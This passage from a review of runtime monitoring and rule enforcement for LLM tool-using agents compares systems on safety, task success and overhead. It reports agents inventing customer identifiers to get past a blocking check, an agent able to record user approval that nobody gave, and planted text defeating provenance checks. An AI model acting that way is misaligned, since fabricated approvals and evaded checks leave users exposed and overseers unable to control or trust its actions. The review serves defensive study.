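| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, online shop | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% | 333 s → 480 s |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, online shop | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% | Not reported |

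The rows are not directly comparable. ContrAgent's first figure is for tasks the policy forbids and its second is for tasks the policy permits, while Agent-C counts a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules. Agent-C's times are averages over the shop and an airline.

Agent-C's design guarantees the 100%, so that result shows that the software works, not that the rules are the right ones. More surprisingly, the agents finished about as many tasks as before, or more. The alternatives did worse in Xiao and colleagues' test. Putting the procedure in the prompt raised safety to 94% but cut success to 64%, and using a second language model as a guard gave 98% safety but only 24% success.

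The checks themselves can be very fast. Another system, *VIGIL* (2026), adds an average of 4.38 seconds per trace, but a single language-model call to translate the rules takes 92.5% of that time, and developers can store the translation and reuse it.

Blocking does not always work so well. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), Sah, Srivastava and colleagues blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Reporting only the number of blocked actions would hide this. When a check stopped them, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past it. Both models were fairly small and open-weight, and newer models may well do better.

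Dantas and colleagues conclude that runtime monitoring is the most mature approach, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They also conclude that no method is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning without making the agent less useful. They rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low" certainty. Only one person selected the studies for their survey, and a later check found 11 relevant ones missing. The survey also lists Agent-C's overhead as "not quantified", although Kamath and colleagues report the times above.

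### Who records the approval

Checking a rule such as "no deletion until approved" requires a reliable record of approvals, which agents' logs often lack. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through an existing monitor, using five rules that forbid risky actions without earlier approval. On AgentDojo, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, the monitor flagged every risky action. In the banking tasks, where harmless users also move money, it flagged 79% of harmless runs. The logs also lack timestamps, so deadlines in minutes or hours can't be checked.

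In 52% of the successful attacks, the monitor raised an alarm before the last harmful call, usually just one call earlier. In another 18% it raised the alarm at that call, and in 30% it never raised one. A monitor that can block calls could have acted on either kind of alarm, but a human supervisor who only receives a warning would rarely have had time to respond.

Even a complete log can contain false entries. Agent-C's developers added a tool called "action_confirmed", which records that the user has agreed to an action. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it misreads the conversation, it can apparently record an approval that nobody gave, and the solver will accept it. Attackers can write to logs too. Kekatos and colleagues also tested rules about where a piece of data, such as a payee, came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs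 that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it stopped the attack without adding false alarms.

Checking tool calls misses attacks that do harm without a malicious call. These made up 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed. In some of them, the agent gave the attacker's answer in its reply.

For an action as serious as isolating a host, engineers can put the tool behind an authorisation gate like the one described for weapons. The approval should have an expiry time and come from the approver's own device, so that the agent cannot write it.
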